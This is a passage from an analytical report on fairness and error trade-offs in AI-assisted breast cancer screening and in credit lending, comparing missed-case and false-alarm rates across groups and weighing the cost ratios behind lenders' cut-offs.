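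Once a biopsy has found cancer, the main concern is treating a cancer that is harmless, and women have accepted far fewer of these errors than false alarms. Pillay and colleagues conclude with moderate certainty that most women would probably accept up to six overdiagnosed cancers to prevent one death. Løberg and colleagues' estimates of how many actually occur work out to 5 to 7.5 for each death prevented. The figure is 10 in the Cochrane review of the screening trials, as summarised in *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about the clinical effectiveness of screening*.

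## Which error gaps between groups matter in cancer screening?

The Dutch radiologists studied by van der Waal and colleagues could find more cancers by flagging more mammograms, but they would raise about 35 false alarms for each extra cancer found. A better way of reading the images can find more cancers with far fewer false alarms for each one. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with an AI system. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the system cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

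Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts in this table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
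| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Missed-case rate | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the group with AI and produced roughly 50 more false alarms. Even allowing for rounding, there were fewer than two extra false alarms per extra cancer found, which is worthwhile if a missed cancer is considered more than twice as bad as a false alarm. Moving a cut-off reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but a better reader can reduce misses with almost no increase in false alarms.

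The fall in the missed-case rate probably overstates the benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but left only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them lowers the missed-case rate, even though radiologists would have found some at the next screening and others might never have caused harm. The data are reasonably compatible with a ratio of interval cancer rates anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18 (the 95% confidence interval). The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on interval cancers, but did not prove it was better.

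Gommers and colleagues found a similar gain in sensitivity across ages and levels of breast density. Women with dense breasts have more to gain because dense tissue can hide tumours. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. With AI, that was about 9 points lower than for all women in the trial, compared with 14 points lower without it, so the gap narrowed without anyone receiving worse screening. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether racial and ethnic groups benefited equally.

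### Does AI read some groups' mammograms worse?

Two large British studies covered more groups, both with authors from the companies that made the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women. The AI alone found 54.1% of cancers with a wrongful-flag rate of 5.7%, and the first human reader found 43.7% with a rate of 4.8%. Both missed-case rates look high because the team counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening.

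The team compared the AI with the first reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, and found no systematic disadvantage for any group. The AI somewhat overestimated risk for Asian women and women in their fifties, though mostly at cut-offs outside the range the clinics would use.

*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports the ARIES study, which covered 306,839 screening visits at three English centres. The study simulated using the AI as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first. The research team included staff of Kheiron and DeepHealth, the companies behind the AI. The false alarms in the table are calculated from the study's detection rates and the share of recalls that found cancer.

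| Group | Cancers found per 1,000, human readers | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | False alarms per 1,000, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.9 | 9.6 | 41 |
| Non-White | 8.0 | 7.9 | 38 |
| Under 60 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 42 |
| 60 and over | 10.2 | 10.0 | 29 |
| Less dense breasts | 7.6 | 7.5 | 31 |
| Denser breasts | 8.9 | 8.8 | 42 |

The AI barely changed the differences between groups. Radiologists may have found fewer cancers per 1,000 non-White women because fewer of those women had cancer or because radiologists missed more cases, so the difference in cancers found doesn't establish a difference in missed-case rates. Follow-up for interval cancers was incomplete, and only one centre supplied data on ethnicity. The analysis also combined Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity women, so good results for one group could hide poor results for another.

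Both studies tested whether the AI did worse than people did within each group, which doesn't show whether all groups get equally good screening. An AI that copied a radiologist who missed twice as many cancers in Black women as in White women would pass this test.

An AI's error rates also differ from those of the clinic that uses it. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), which also has Google co-authors, 22 human readers settled cases that needed a further decision. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that later became interval cancers, but the readers overruled most of those flags, and only 9% remained. A group's missed-case rate therefore depends on when people trust the AI as well as on what it flags.

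### Who gets the false alarms?

Breast density also affects the risk of a false positive. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, trained an AI model to separate normal patches of mammograms from suspicious ones. After adjusting for age and race, they found that the risk of a false positive was 1.9 times as high in heterogeneously dense breasts as in almost entirely fatty ones, and 2.5 times as high in extremely dense breasts. Race made no significant difference after adjustment.

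The result applies to image patches, and a patch counted as "suspicious" if a radiologist had marked it, whether or not the woman had cancer. It therefore doesn't give a rate of unnecessary recalls. But it suggests that an audit by race alone could overlook the women most exposed to false alarms.

Earlier surgery has a similar effect. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 mammograms at Johns Hopkins, an American university hospital. The AI, a later version of the one in MASAI, gave its highest risk label to 2.7% of women without cancer who had never had breast surgery or a biopsy marker (confidence interval 2.5 to 2.9%), and to 5.9% of those who had had surgery (5.1 to 6.9%). The intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

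Missed cases were much harder to compare. The AI gave at least an intermediate risk score to 19 of the 21 cancers in the surgery group (90.5%), close to the 92.1% in women without surgery or markers. Ambinder and colleagues conclude that sensitivity was "preserved". But the interval for the surgery group runs from 71 to 97%, so the AI could be missing from 3 to 29% of these women's cancers.

### Why equal missed-case rates are hard to verify

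Only women with cancer provide information about the missed-case rate, and a screening programme sees few of them. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between two groups, using the usual 5% significance level. If the error rates are a and b, the number of relevant people needed in each group is about

7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)².

The relevant people for missed cases are women with cancer, and for wrongful flags they are women without it. The table's last column assumes 8 cancers per 1,000 women, about the rate in the AI group of the MASAI trial.

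| Gap to detect | Relevant people per group | Women screened per group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-case rates of 20% and 25% | 1,091 with cancer | 136,000 |
| Wrongful-flag rates of 4% and 5% | 6,742 without cancer | 6,800 |
| Wrongful-flag rates of 5% and 10% | 432 without cancer | 435 |

In the first two rows, one group's rate is a quarter higher than the other's, but the audit of misses needs 20 times as many women as the audit of wrongful flags. In the first and last rows, the gap is 5 percentage points, the tolerance that Wu, Blume and Yeung suggest, and the audit of misses needs over 300 times as many. That audit would need more cancers for each group than the 775 in MASAI.

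Comparing an AI with a radiologist inside one group takes fewer women, because both read the same mammograms and only the ones they disagree on affect the comparison. Kelly and colleagues estimate that 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms, would be enough to estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points. Many groups are smaller than that. In their data, the AI's sensitivity among women from the most deprived tenth of areas was 7 points higher than the first reader's, but the interval ran from 10.3 points lower to 24.4 points higher. The AI therefore failed the test of being no more than 5 points worse, even though its measured sensitivity was higher.

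It also failed for women of mixed ethnicity, with a sensitivity 4.8 points lower than the first reader's. Only 21 of these women had cancer, so the gap amounts to one fewer detected cancer. In Warren and colleagues' study, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases.

Even in a larger sample, recorded misses would depend on how much testing each group gets. Extra MRI scans of women at high risk found half of the 18 cancers that radiologists missed in the Johns Hopkins study. Kelly and colleagues excluded women without a follow-up screening and acknowledge that this may have removed some who could not attend regularly for social or economic reasons. Their study would therefore not show whether the AI missed more cancers in those women.

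### The cheaper error gets audited

Clinics can count recalls within days, while interval cancers take years to appear. Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI at 12 London sites across two screening services, without letting it affect anyone's care. After about two weeks, it had flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers had flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had no cancer outcomes yet, so it used the recall rate as a guide and raised the AI's cut-offs. Two months of data from both services were still not enough for a conclusive fairness analysis.

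A clinic that monitors an AI in this way would soon notice if the AI was recalling too many Asian women, but might take years to notice that it was missing too many of their cancers, which is the more harmful error. Reducing the recalls could also cause the AI to miss more cancers. For example, Johns Hopkins could lower the surgery group's rate of wrongful flags to 2.7% by raising the AI's cut-off for those women. The clinic would see wrongful flags fall within weeks, but with only 21 cancers to judge by, it could not tell how many more the AI was missing.

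Differences between scanners can also create error gaps. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one AI on three kinds of mammography machine in Switzerland and found that its performance varied considerably between them. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. Women who live near different clinics could therefore have different error rates even if the AI treats people of every age and ethnicity alike. Differences in recall rates would show up quickly, but differences in missed cancers would be harder to detect. The Swiss study had only 15 interval cancers among 22,673 mammograms.

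### When the gap is outside the classifier

A group can be worse off even when radiologists miss fewer of its cancers. Pennsylvania requires insurers to pay for extra scans, such as MRI, for some women whose mammograms are likely to miss cancer. *Racial Differences in Screening Eligibility by Breast Density After State-Level Insurance Expansion* (Mahmoud, Ehsan and colleagues, 2025) applied the law's main criteria to 68,478 women screened at a Philadelphia hospital. Women qualified if they had extremely dense breasts, or if they had heterogeneously dense breasts and a lifetime cancer risk above 20%.

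| | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by mammogram | 215 | 178 |
| Cancers missed | 17 | 35 |
| Missed-case rate | 7% | 16% |
| Women who qualify for extra scans | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Missed cancers in women who qualify | 0 of 17 | 10 of 35 |

Black women in the United States are about 40% more likely to die of breast cancer than White women, and the extra scans would have reached none of the Black women whose cancers were missed. Yet an auditor who looked only at mammograms would conclude that White women were worse served, and a clinic that equalised missed-case rates would direct its efforts towards them. The numbers are small, and other research has found more misses among Black women. Still, an insurance rule can leave a group without help that no adjustment to the mammogram reader would provide.

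Offering scans to everyone with dense breasts would reach 9 of the 17 missed cancers in Black women and 26 of the 35 in White women. By the authors' figures, that would take about 650 scans per missed cancer among Black women and 370 among White women. Most of those scans would not cause a false alarm, so these numbers can't be compared directly with a cost ratio. The authors nevertheless consider the wider rule unaffordable at present.

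The age at which screening starts also determines who can benefit. The *Final Recommendation Statement* of the USPSTF, an American expert panel, recommends a mammogram every two years for all women from 40 to 74. Because groups reach the same risk at different ages, a shared starting age can mean that they start screening at different levels of risk. In *Race and Ethnicity–Adjusted Age Recommendation for Initiating Breast Cancer Screening*, Chen, Kharazmi and Fallah (2023) used records of 415,277 deaths to calculate the age at which each racial or ethnic group's ten-year risk of dying of breast cancer matches that of the average woman at 40 or 50.

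| Group | Same risk as average at 40 | Same risk as average at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 34 | 42 |
| White | 41 | 51 |
| Hispanic | 43 | 57 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 44 | 57 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 44 | 61 |

The calculation leaves out the harms of screening and assumes that women at higher risk of death have more to gain from being screened. That may be wrong if they die because their tumours grow too fast for screening to catch or because their treatment comes late. The records also include women who had been screened, so a low death rate in one group may be partly due to screening.

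*Identifying Equitable Screening Mammography Strategies for Black Women in the United States* (2021) describes a simulation that did count harms, and that modelled tumour types, breast density and treatment separately for Black and White women. According to I.M. Matters (2021), a publication for American physicians, screening Black women every two years was most efficient when it started at age 45 and most equitable when it started at 40. Georgetown Lombardi's *Starting Mammography at Age 40 Would Reduce Disparities in Deaths* says that starting at 40 would give Black women the same ratio of benefits to harms as White women who start at 50. Chen and colleagues cite the model's estimate that this would shrink the gap in deaths by 57%. Closing the rest of the gap would need other remedies, such as faster and more complete treatment.

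### Which gaps are worth closing?

Lowering a group's cut-off does more good than harm as long as the number of extra false alarms per extra cancer found stays below the cost ratio. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women in a group with 80 cancers. It misses 25% of them, compared with 20% in another group, so it must find 4 more cancers to close the gap. The table shows the net benefit, in units of one false alarm, if finding each extra cancer adds 35 false alarms, as in the Dutch programme, or 70, as might happen in a group with very dense breasts.

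| False alarms per extra cancer | Ratio of 32 | Ratio of 49 | Ratio of 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | −12 | +56 | +508 |
| 70 | −152 | −84 | +368 |

At a ratio of 49, closing the gap helps the first group, but in the second the extra false alarms outweigh the cancers found. At 162, the ratio that American radiologists' recalls imply, closing the gap helps both groups. The calculation does not use the other group's missed-case rate. If lowering the cut-off is worthwhile, the clinic should lower it even where there is no gap. A gap is therefore a reason to check the cut-off, and the ratio determines whether to move it.

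Screening may prevent more deaths per false alarm in one group than in another. In modelling reported by AJMC (2024), an American health care journal, starting screening at 40 instead of 50 would prevent about 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women overall and 1.8 more per 1,000 Black women. If the extra decade of screening causes 500 false alarms per 1,000 women in both cases, that is about 385 false alarms per death prevented overall and 278 among Black women. Someone willing to accept up to 300 false alarms to prevent one death would therefore start screening Black women at 40 and the average woman later. This argument for different starting ages depends on how many deaths screening prevents in each group, so it would hold even if radiologists missed the same share of cancers in every group.

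A clinic could also close a gap by giving the better-served group worse care. Suppose its AI works on only some of its machines, so the clinic turns it off everywhere to give all women the same service. If the AI performs as it did in MASAI, the missed-case rate among women who had been getting it would rise from 19.5% to 26.2%, or about 5 more missed cases in a group with 80 cancers. False alarms would barely fall and the other women would not benefit, so the change would do harm at any realistic cost ratio.

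In the Dutch programme, raising the better-served group's cut-off would avoid about 18 false alarms for each extra cancer missed, which is worthwhile only if the cost ratio is below 18. At such a ratio, the clinic would have the same reason to raise the cut-off even if there were no gap between the groups, so no cost ratio supports making one group's care worse just to match another's.

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 measures of fairness and found that most compare performance between groups, while only one measures clinical usefulness. It also describes an alternative view, that every group should get at least a minimum acceptable level of performance. A clinic can't meet that standard by making care worse for the best-served group. The standard is also easier to check.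 If the missed-case rate is near 20%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points in one group takes about 250 cancers, while measuring the difference between two groups with the same precision takes about 490 cancers in each.

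## How much worse is a wrongful refusal than a loan that defaults?

A woman who has a mammogram bears most of the harm if the clinic misses a cancer or wrongly flags her. In lending, the lender bears part of the harm too. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money and the borrower may end up with debt collectors and a damaged credit record. When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses a profit and the applicant loses the benefit of the loan. The cost ratio therefore depends on whose losses it includes.

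In lending, the ratio is the harm of a default divided by the harm of a wrongful refusal, so a ratio below 1 means the refusal is the worse mistake. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* puts the ratio for credit cards far below 0.1 but gives no figures for either harm.

### The lender's ratio

Suppose a loan of 10,000 earns the lender 1,000 if the borrower repays, and a default costs the lender 6,000 after recoveries. A default is then 6 times as costly as a wrongful refusal, so the cut-off is a default risk of 1/7, or about 14%. A hundred applicants with a 10% risk of default would earn the lender 30,000 in total, while a hundred with a 20% risk would cost it 40,000.

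Ratios in the research literature are similar. The cost matrix that Elkan criticised, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), gives a ratio of 5. Hardt and colleagues used 82/18, or about 4.6, in their study of American credit scores.

The German figure is weak evidence about lending today. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same records, dates the loans to 1973–75 and warns of severe coding errors in the version that most researchers use. Bad loans also make up 300 of the 1,000 loans in the sample, a far larger share than the bank had. The 1994 documentation requires users to apply the cost matrix and the 2019 documentation makes it optional, but neither explains where the 5 comes from.

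A lender's ratio also changes with the price of the loan. If a default still costs 6,000, a lender that earns more from each good borrower can accept more risk.

| Earned if the borrower repays | Cost ratio | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 25% |
| 6,000 | 1 | 50% |

Coraglia, Genco and colleagues (2024) built a simple profit model for the German records in *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool*. In their model, the bank loses 20% of the amount lent on each bad loan and earns the interest on each good one. The ratio of the cost of a default to the cost of a wrongful refusal is therefore 0.2 divided by the interest rate. This matches the official ratio of 5 only if the bank earns 4% on a loan, and falls to 2 if it earns 10%. They note that a realistic estimate would also depend on the type of product, the type of borrower and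 the length of the loan.

High interest rates can make very lenient lending profitable. One of South Africa's largest small-loan companies charged 11.75% a month on the original balance of a four-month loan, or 47% of the amount borrowed. Even if defaulters repaid nothing, a default would cost the company about 2.1 times as much as a wrongful refusal (100/47), so before staff costs it could break even on applicants with a default risk of about 32%. Yet its branches turned away half of all new applicants, and its managers suspected this was too strict.

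In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) used a lender's computers to tell loan officers to approve a random selection of applicants the officers had just rejected as slightly too risky. Of the 172 resulting loans, 71.5% were repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary loans to new customers. By a conservative estimate, the extra loans made a profit of about $32 each, though Karlan and Zinman call their profit figures speculative.

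### What a loan does for people near the cut-off

The same experiment shows how refusal harmed applicants. Researchers surveyed 626 of them six to twelve months later. Those the computer had selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it had not selected. They were also 5.8 points less likely to report that someone in the household had gone hungry in the past month, and 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line. All the applicants had jobs when they applied, and borrowers often spent loans on transport, so the money may have helped people keep getting to work. Loan officers approved only about half of the applicants the computer selected, so the effect of getting a loan was roughly twice as large as these differences.

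The selected applicants scored somewhat worse on a combined measure of stress and depression. However, J-PAL, a research centre that summarises the experiment, reports that men had fewer symptoms of depression despite feeling more stress. The average effect across all outcomes was still positive.

That average puts a rough upper limit on the borrower's own cost ratio. About 71.5% of marginal borrowers repaid in full and 28.5% did not. If the group gained overall, the average loss to a borrower who defaulted must have been less than 71.5/28.5, or about 2.5, times the average gain to one who repaid. This estimate treats everyone who failed to repay in full as a defaulter, and it relies on an index that gives hunger, income and stress comparable weights. Ratios of 0.1 and 2 would both fit the result.

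British payday loans had the opposite effect. These loans averaged £260 for 17 days, at annual rates of around 500%. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt used records of almost every such loan made in 2012 and 2013 for *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* Lenders approved applicants by credit score, so the researchers could compare first-time applicants just above a lender's cut-off with nearly identical people just below it. They could also check whether people refused by one lender had borrowed from another.

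For the first two or three months, the loans slightly reduced the chance of financial trouble. After six to twelve months, borrowers were 31 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment on another debt, had about £116 more debt in default, and were more likely to have exceeded their overdraft limit. The harm seemed smaller for people with better credit scores, but that comparison relied on statistical adjustment instead of the cut-offs. The study did not measure the value of the cash in an emergency. Britain has since capped the price of payday loans and tightened affordability checks.

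A borrower can repay a payday loan on time and then miss a credit card payment as a result. The payday lender would count that loan as a success and a refusal as a mistake, even though the refusal would have left the applicant better off. In such cases a wrongful refusal benefits the applicant, and the formula for the cut-off does not work, because there is no harm from refusal to weigh against the harm from default.

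Other evidence suggests that the effect depends heavily on the kind of credit. Anders and Skiba (2022), in *Regulation on the Margin*, studied American states' limits on the size of online payday loans and found that customers had very little access to other credit and that larger loans might ease their problems. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, repeated the South African method with small-business owners in Manila. Their results did not support the usual claim that credit increases profits, business size and household spending.

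Economists at Britain's financial regulator examined interest-free "buy now, pay later" credit in *Distress deferred?* (Chan, de Mauro and colleagues, 2025). They compared customers on either side of 580 score cut-offs that four lenders used to set credit limits. Extra borrowing made late repayment of this credit somewhat more likely, but they found no clear evidence that it caused missed payments on other debts. Few of the lenders charged late fees at the time, and the estimates for particular income and risk groups were too imprecise to rule out some harm.

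### What a default does to the borrower

Default can also keep people out of work, because it stays on their credit record. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) uses a natural experiment in Sweden to estimate that keeping negative information on a person's record for one more year reduced employment by 3 percentage points and wages by $1,000.

American results are different. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) found that when a bankruptcy disappeared from people's credit reports, their borrowing rose substantially but their employment and earnings hardly changed. *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017) followed 246,000 people after a record of bankruptcy or unpaid debt was removed from their reports at seven years. These people then held more credit cards,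 with higher limits and balances.

These studies isolate the effect of the record, so they leave out other consequences of default. The South African lender, for example, pursued defaulters through collection agents, court summonses and deductions from wages. The studies also suggest that default causes some of the same harm as refusal, because it can keep a person short of credit for years.

### Adding the costs together

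No study gives a full set of costs for one loan, but an invented example shows how the ratio depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a borrower who repays a 10,000 loan ends up 2,000 better off after paying the interest. A borrower who defaults keeps the 6,000 that the lender cannot recover, but suffers harm worth 8,000 from debt collection, lost credit and lost earnings, for a net loss of 2,000.

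| Whose costs count | Cost of a default | Cost of a wrongful refusal | Cost ratio | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 6,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 14% |
| Borrower | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| Both | 8,000 | 3,000 | 2.7 | 27% |

The lender's 6,000 loss is money the borrower keeps, so it cancels out in the last row and leaves only the 8,000 of harm. A full social ratio would also include effects on relatives, employers and other borrowers.

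In this example, Wu, Blume and Yeung are right that a lender's own ratio is too high for society. On average, the lender would lose 400 by lending to an applicant with a 20% risk of default, but the applicant would gain 1,200, so the loan would be worth making if someone covered the lender's loss. The lender refuses all applicants with a risk between 14% and 27%, although lending to them would do more good than harm.

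When a loan is worse for borrowers, the social ratio can be higher than the lender's. If repaying borrowers gained only 200 and defaulters lost 4,000 on balance, the combined ratio would be 10,000/1,200, or 8.3. The cut-off would then be 11%, and the lender would be approving some people it ought to refuse. The British payday results suggest this is a realistic possibility for expensive credit.

### Could the ratio be far below 0.1?

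For the ratio to be 0.1 and the cut-off 91%, a wrongful refusal in the example would have to cost the lender and applicant 80,000 between them, ten times as much as a default. The lender loses only 1,000 of that, so the applicant would have to lose 79,000 by not getting a loan of 10,000. That could happen occasionally, perhaps if the loan would have prevented an eviction that led to the loss of a job, but it can hardly be typical of credit cards.

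The ratio could also be very low if defaults were almost harmless. If a wrongful refusal costs 3,000, a default would have to cost less than 300 in total. Even if the lender's loss is treated as only a transfer to a poorer person, the borrower would have to be almost unharmed by the default. The Swedish estimate of $1,000 in lost wages from one extra year on the record makes that doubtful, at least outside the United States.

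If access to credit is so valuable that one refusal does great harm, a default that makes credit scarce for the borrower for years must do great harm too.

Giving the borrower's losses more weight than the lender's only moves the combined ratio closer to the borrower's own, which is 1 in the example. The combined ratio can fall below 0.1 only if default costs borrowers less than a tenth of what repaying borrowers gain, or if defaulting borrowers come out ahead by keeping the money. In the latter case the loan works as a gift, and giving poor households money directly would help them without exposing them to debt collectors.

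Suppose a lender with a 91% cut-off makes loans to 100 people who each have a 90% chance of default. The ten who repay gain 2,000 each and the ninety who default lose 2,000 each, so together the borrowers are 160,000 worse off. The lender loses 530,000. To break even on these loans alone, it would have to earn 54,000 on each 10,000 loan that was repaid.

In practice the lender would try to recover its losses from safer customers. The next table uses the population from the start of the report, in which 500 people have a 1% risk, 300 a 5% risk, 100 a 20% risk and 100 a 60% risk. Nobody's risk is above 91%, so everyone gets a loan under the lenient rule. The last row adds 200 people with an 80% risk who apply once they hear that the lender will accept them.

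| Who gets a loan | Repaid | Defaults | Profit | Earnings per repaid loan needed for a profit of 660,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a risk below 14% | 780 | 20 | 660,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone | 900 | 100 | 300,000 | 1,400 |
| Everyone, plus the new applicants | 940 | 260 | −620,000 | 2,360 |

The people with a 1% risk would have little reason to stay. A rival that lent only to them could break even by earning about 61 on each repaid loan. If they all left, the first lender would need to earn about 3,440 per repaid loan to break even, and the higher price would probably push more of its remaining customers into default. A law that imposed the same cut-off on every lender would stop rivals from doing this, but safe borrowers would have to pay the higher price or stop borrowing.

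Even the South African lender's very high price justified a cut-off of only about 32%. The evidence is compatible with a social ratio below the lender's, and perhaps below 1 for some kinds of loan, but none of it supports a ratio far below 0.1.

### When a refusal hurts some people more

Wu, Blume and Yeung's strongest reason for a low ratio is that refusals hurt poor households most. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, builds this concern into the fairness rule itself. Equal opportunity counts every wrongful refusal the same, but Ramnarayan would weight each one by how much the loan would have been worth to someone with that income, and then make the average weighted harm equal across groups:

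harm to a group = sum over incomes of (share of the group's creditworthy members who have that income and get a refusal) × (value of a loan at that income).

Ramnarayan compares a loan applicant earning $25,000 with one earning $120,000. The poorer applicant might use the loan to buy a car and reach better jobs, while the richer one would gain less from the same sum. In a common economic model, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so refusing the poorer applicant does 4.8 times as much harm.

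Suppose that 80% of the creditworthy people in group A earn $25,000 and 20% earn $120,000, while in group B the proportions are reversed. If the lender wrongly refuses 10% of people at both incomes, the groups have equal error rates, but refusals do 2.3 times as much harm per person in group A. The lender could equalise the harm by cutting the rate across the whole of group A to about 4.4%, or by raising it across the whole of group B to 23%, though the second change would not help anyone in group A.

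The rule requires a value for a loan at every income. If that value rose without limit as income approached zero, lenders might have to accept every applicant without an income, so Ramnarayan caps it. Ramnarayan also acknowledges that loans people cannot repay may do more damage to the poor by trapping them in debt, but leaves open how to weight that harm.

The cut-off depends heavily on how poverty affects the harm of default. Suppose the borrower's figures in the earlier example describe someone earning $120,000. For someone earning $25,000, the combined ratio depends on which losses poverty makes 4.8 times as large.

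| Applicant | Cost ratio | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $120,000 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Earns $25,000, and both errors hurt 4.8 times as much | 1.5 | 40% |
| Earns $25,000, and only refusal hurts 4.8 times as much | 0.75 | 57% |

Even on the most favourable assumption, the ratio is far above 0.1. It would get that low only for someone earning about $3,000 a year, and only if default harmed that person no more than it would harm someone earning $120,000.

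These cut-offs differ by income, so two applicants with the same income and risk would get the same decision whatever their demographic group. If the reason for leniency is that refusals hurt poor people more, lenders can be more lenient with poor applicants without equalising any rate between groups. A poor applicant from a mostly rich group would then benefit as much as one from a mostly poor group.

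### Price and loan size

Lenders also decide how much to lend and what to charge. A lender that would refuse someone with a 20% risk of default at the standard price could make a small profit by charging that person enough to earn 2,000 on the loan instead of 1,000, provided the higher price did not push the risk above 25%.

A smaller loan is profitable only if it lowers the person's risk of default, since a loan of 2,000 that earns 200 when repaid and loses 1,200 on default still has a loss-to-profit ratio of 6. But in *Information Asymmetries in Consumer Credit Markets*, Dobbie and Skiba (2013) found that a loan that was $50 larger reduced the chance of default by 17 to 33% among American payday borrowers. A reduction of that size would lower a 20% risk to between 13% and 17%, which could be enough to turn a refusal into an approval. Whether someone defaults therefore depends partly on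 the loan they are offered, whereas a clinic's decision doesn't affect whether a woman already has cancer.

A lender can also wrongly refuse two groups at the same rate but offer one of them worse terms. Suppose each group contains 900 creditworthy applicants. The lender approves 90% of them in both groups but charges one group 1,000 more per loan, so its 810 borrowers pay 810,000 extra in total. If the lender instead charged everyone the same but wrongly refused 10 percentage points more of that group, 90 more people would each lose a loan worth 2,000 to them, a total loss of 180,000. An audit of refusals would detect only this smaller loss.

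## What happens when lenders equalise one error rate?

In lending, Wu, Blume and Yeung want wrongful refusals to be equally common in every group. Hardt and colleagues had proposed the same rule in 2016, calling it equal opportunity, and compared it with four other ways of lending on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Their test covers the rule's cost to a lender in a single round of lending, but not what happens to borrowers who default or whether a lender may legally use the rule.

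### Five ways to lend on the same scores

The scores run from 300 to 850, and higher scores mean lower risk. The data record whether each person was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, and whether they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan. About 18% of people with that score defaulted on at least one debt, so Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even at a default risk of 18%, which gives a cost ratio of 82/18, or about 4.6. They count repayment as the positive outcome, so their names for the two errors are the reverse of this report's.

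| Rule | How the lender sets its cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A separate score for each group, at which 18% of that group default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 18% of all people default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Separate scores that give every group the same wrongful-refusal rate | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two scores for each group, with a lottery in between, that make both error rates equal | 80.2% |
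| Demographic parity | Separate scores that give the same share of every group a loan | 69.8% |

The maximum-profit rule applies the same cost ratio to everyone. Using a single score cutoff for everyone applied slightly different ratios, because a given score meant a slightly different risk in different groups, and this reduced the lender's profit by 0.7%. Under both rules, creditworthy Black people had a much harder time getting a loan than creditworthy white or Asian people, but demographic parity reversed this gap.

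Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, while equalised odds, which equalises both error rates, cost 19.8%. The gap arose because the scores predicted repayment best for white people. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to avoid white defaulters, but equalised odds requires it to make as many mistakes about white applicants as about the group it predicts worst. Equalised odds also makes loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy people in every group.

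Hardt and colleagues chose to equalise the rate of wrongful refusals because they think people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan, not because of the cost ratio. At this lender's ratio of 4.6, a default is the costlier mistake, so equalising the costlier mistake would mean equalising the share of defaulters who get loans. Wu, Blume and Yeung arrive at the same rule as Hardt and colleagues by assuming that society's ratio is far below 0.1, which the evidence on refusals and defaults does not support.

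Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders an incentive to predict better. A lender that maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to collect better data on a small group, and creditworthy people in that group then go without loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve more people from a group it predicts badly, including more who will default. Poor prediction then costs the lender money, some of which it can recover by improving its predictions.

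### What counts as a default

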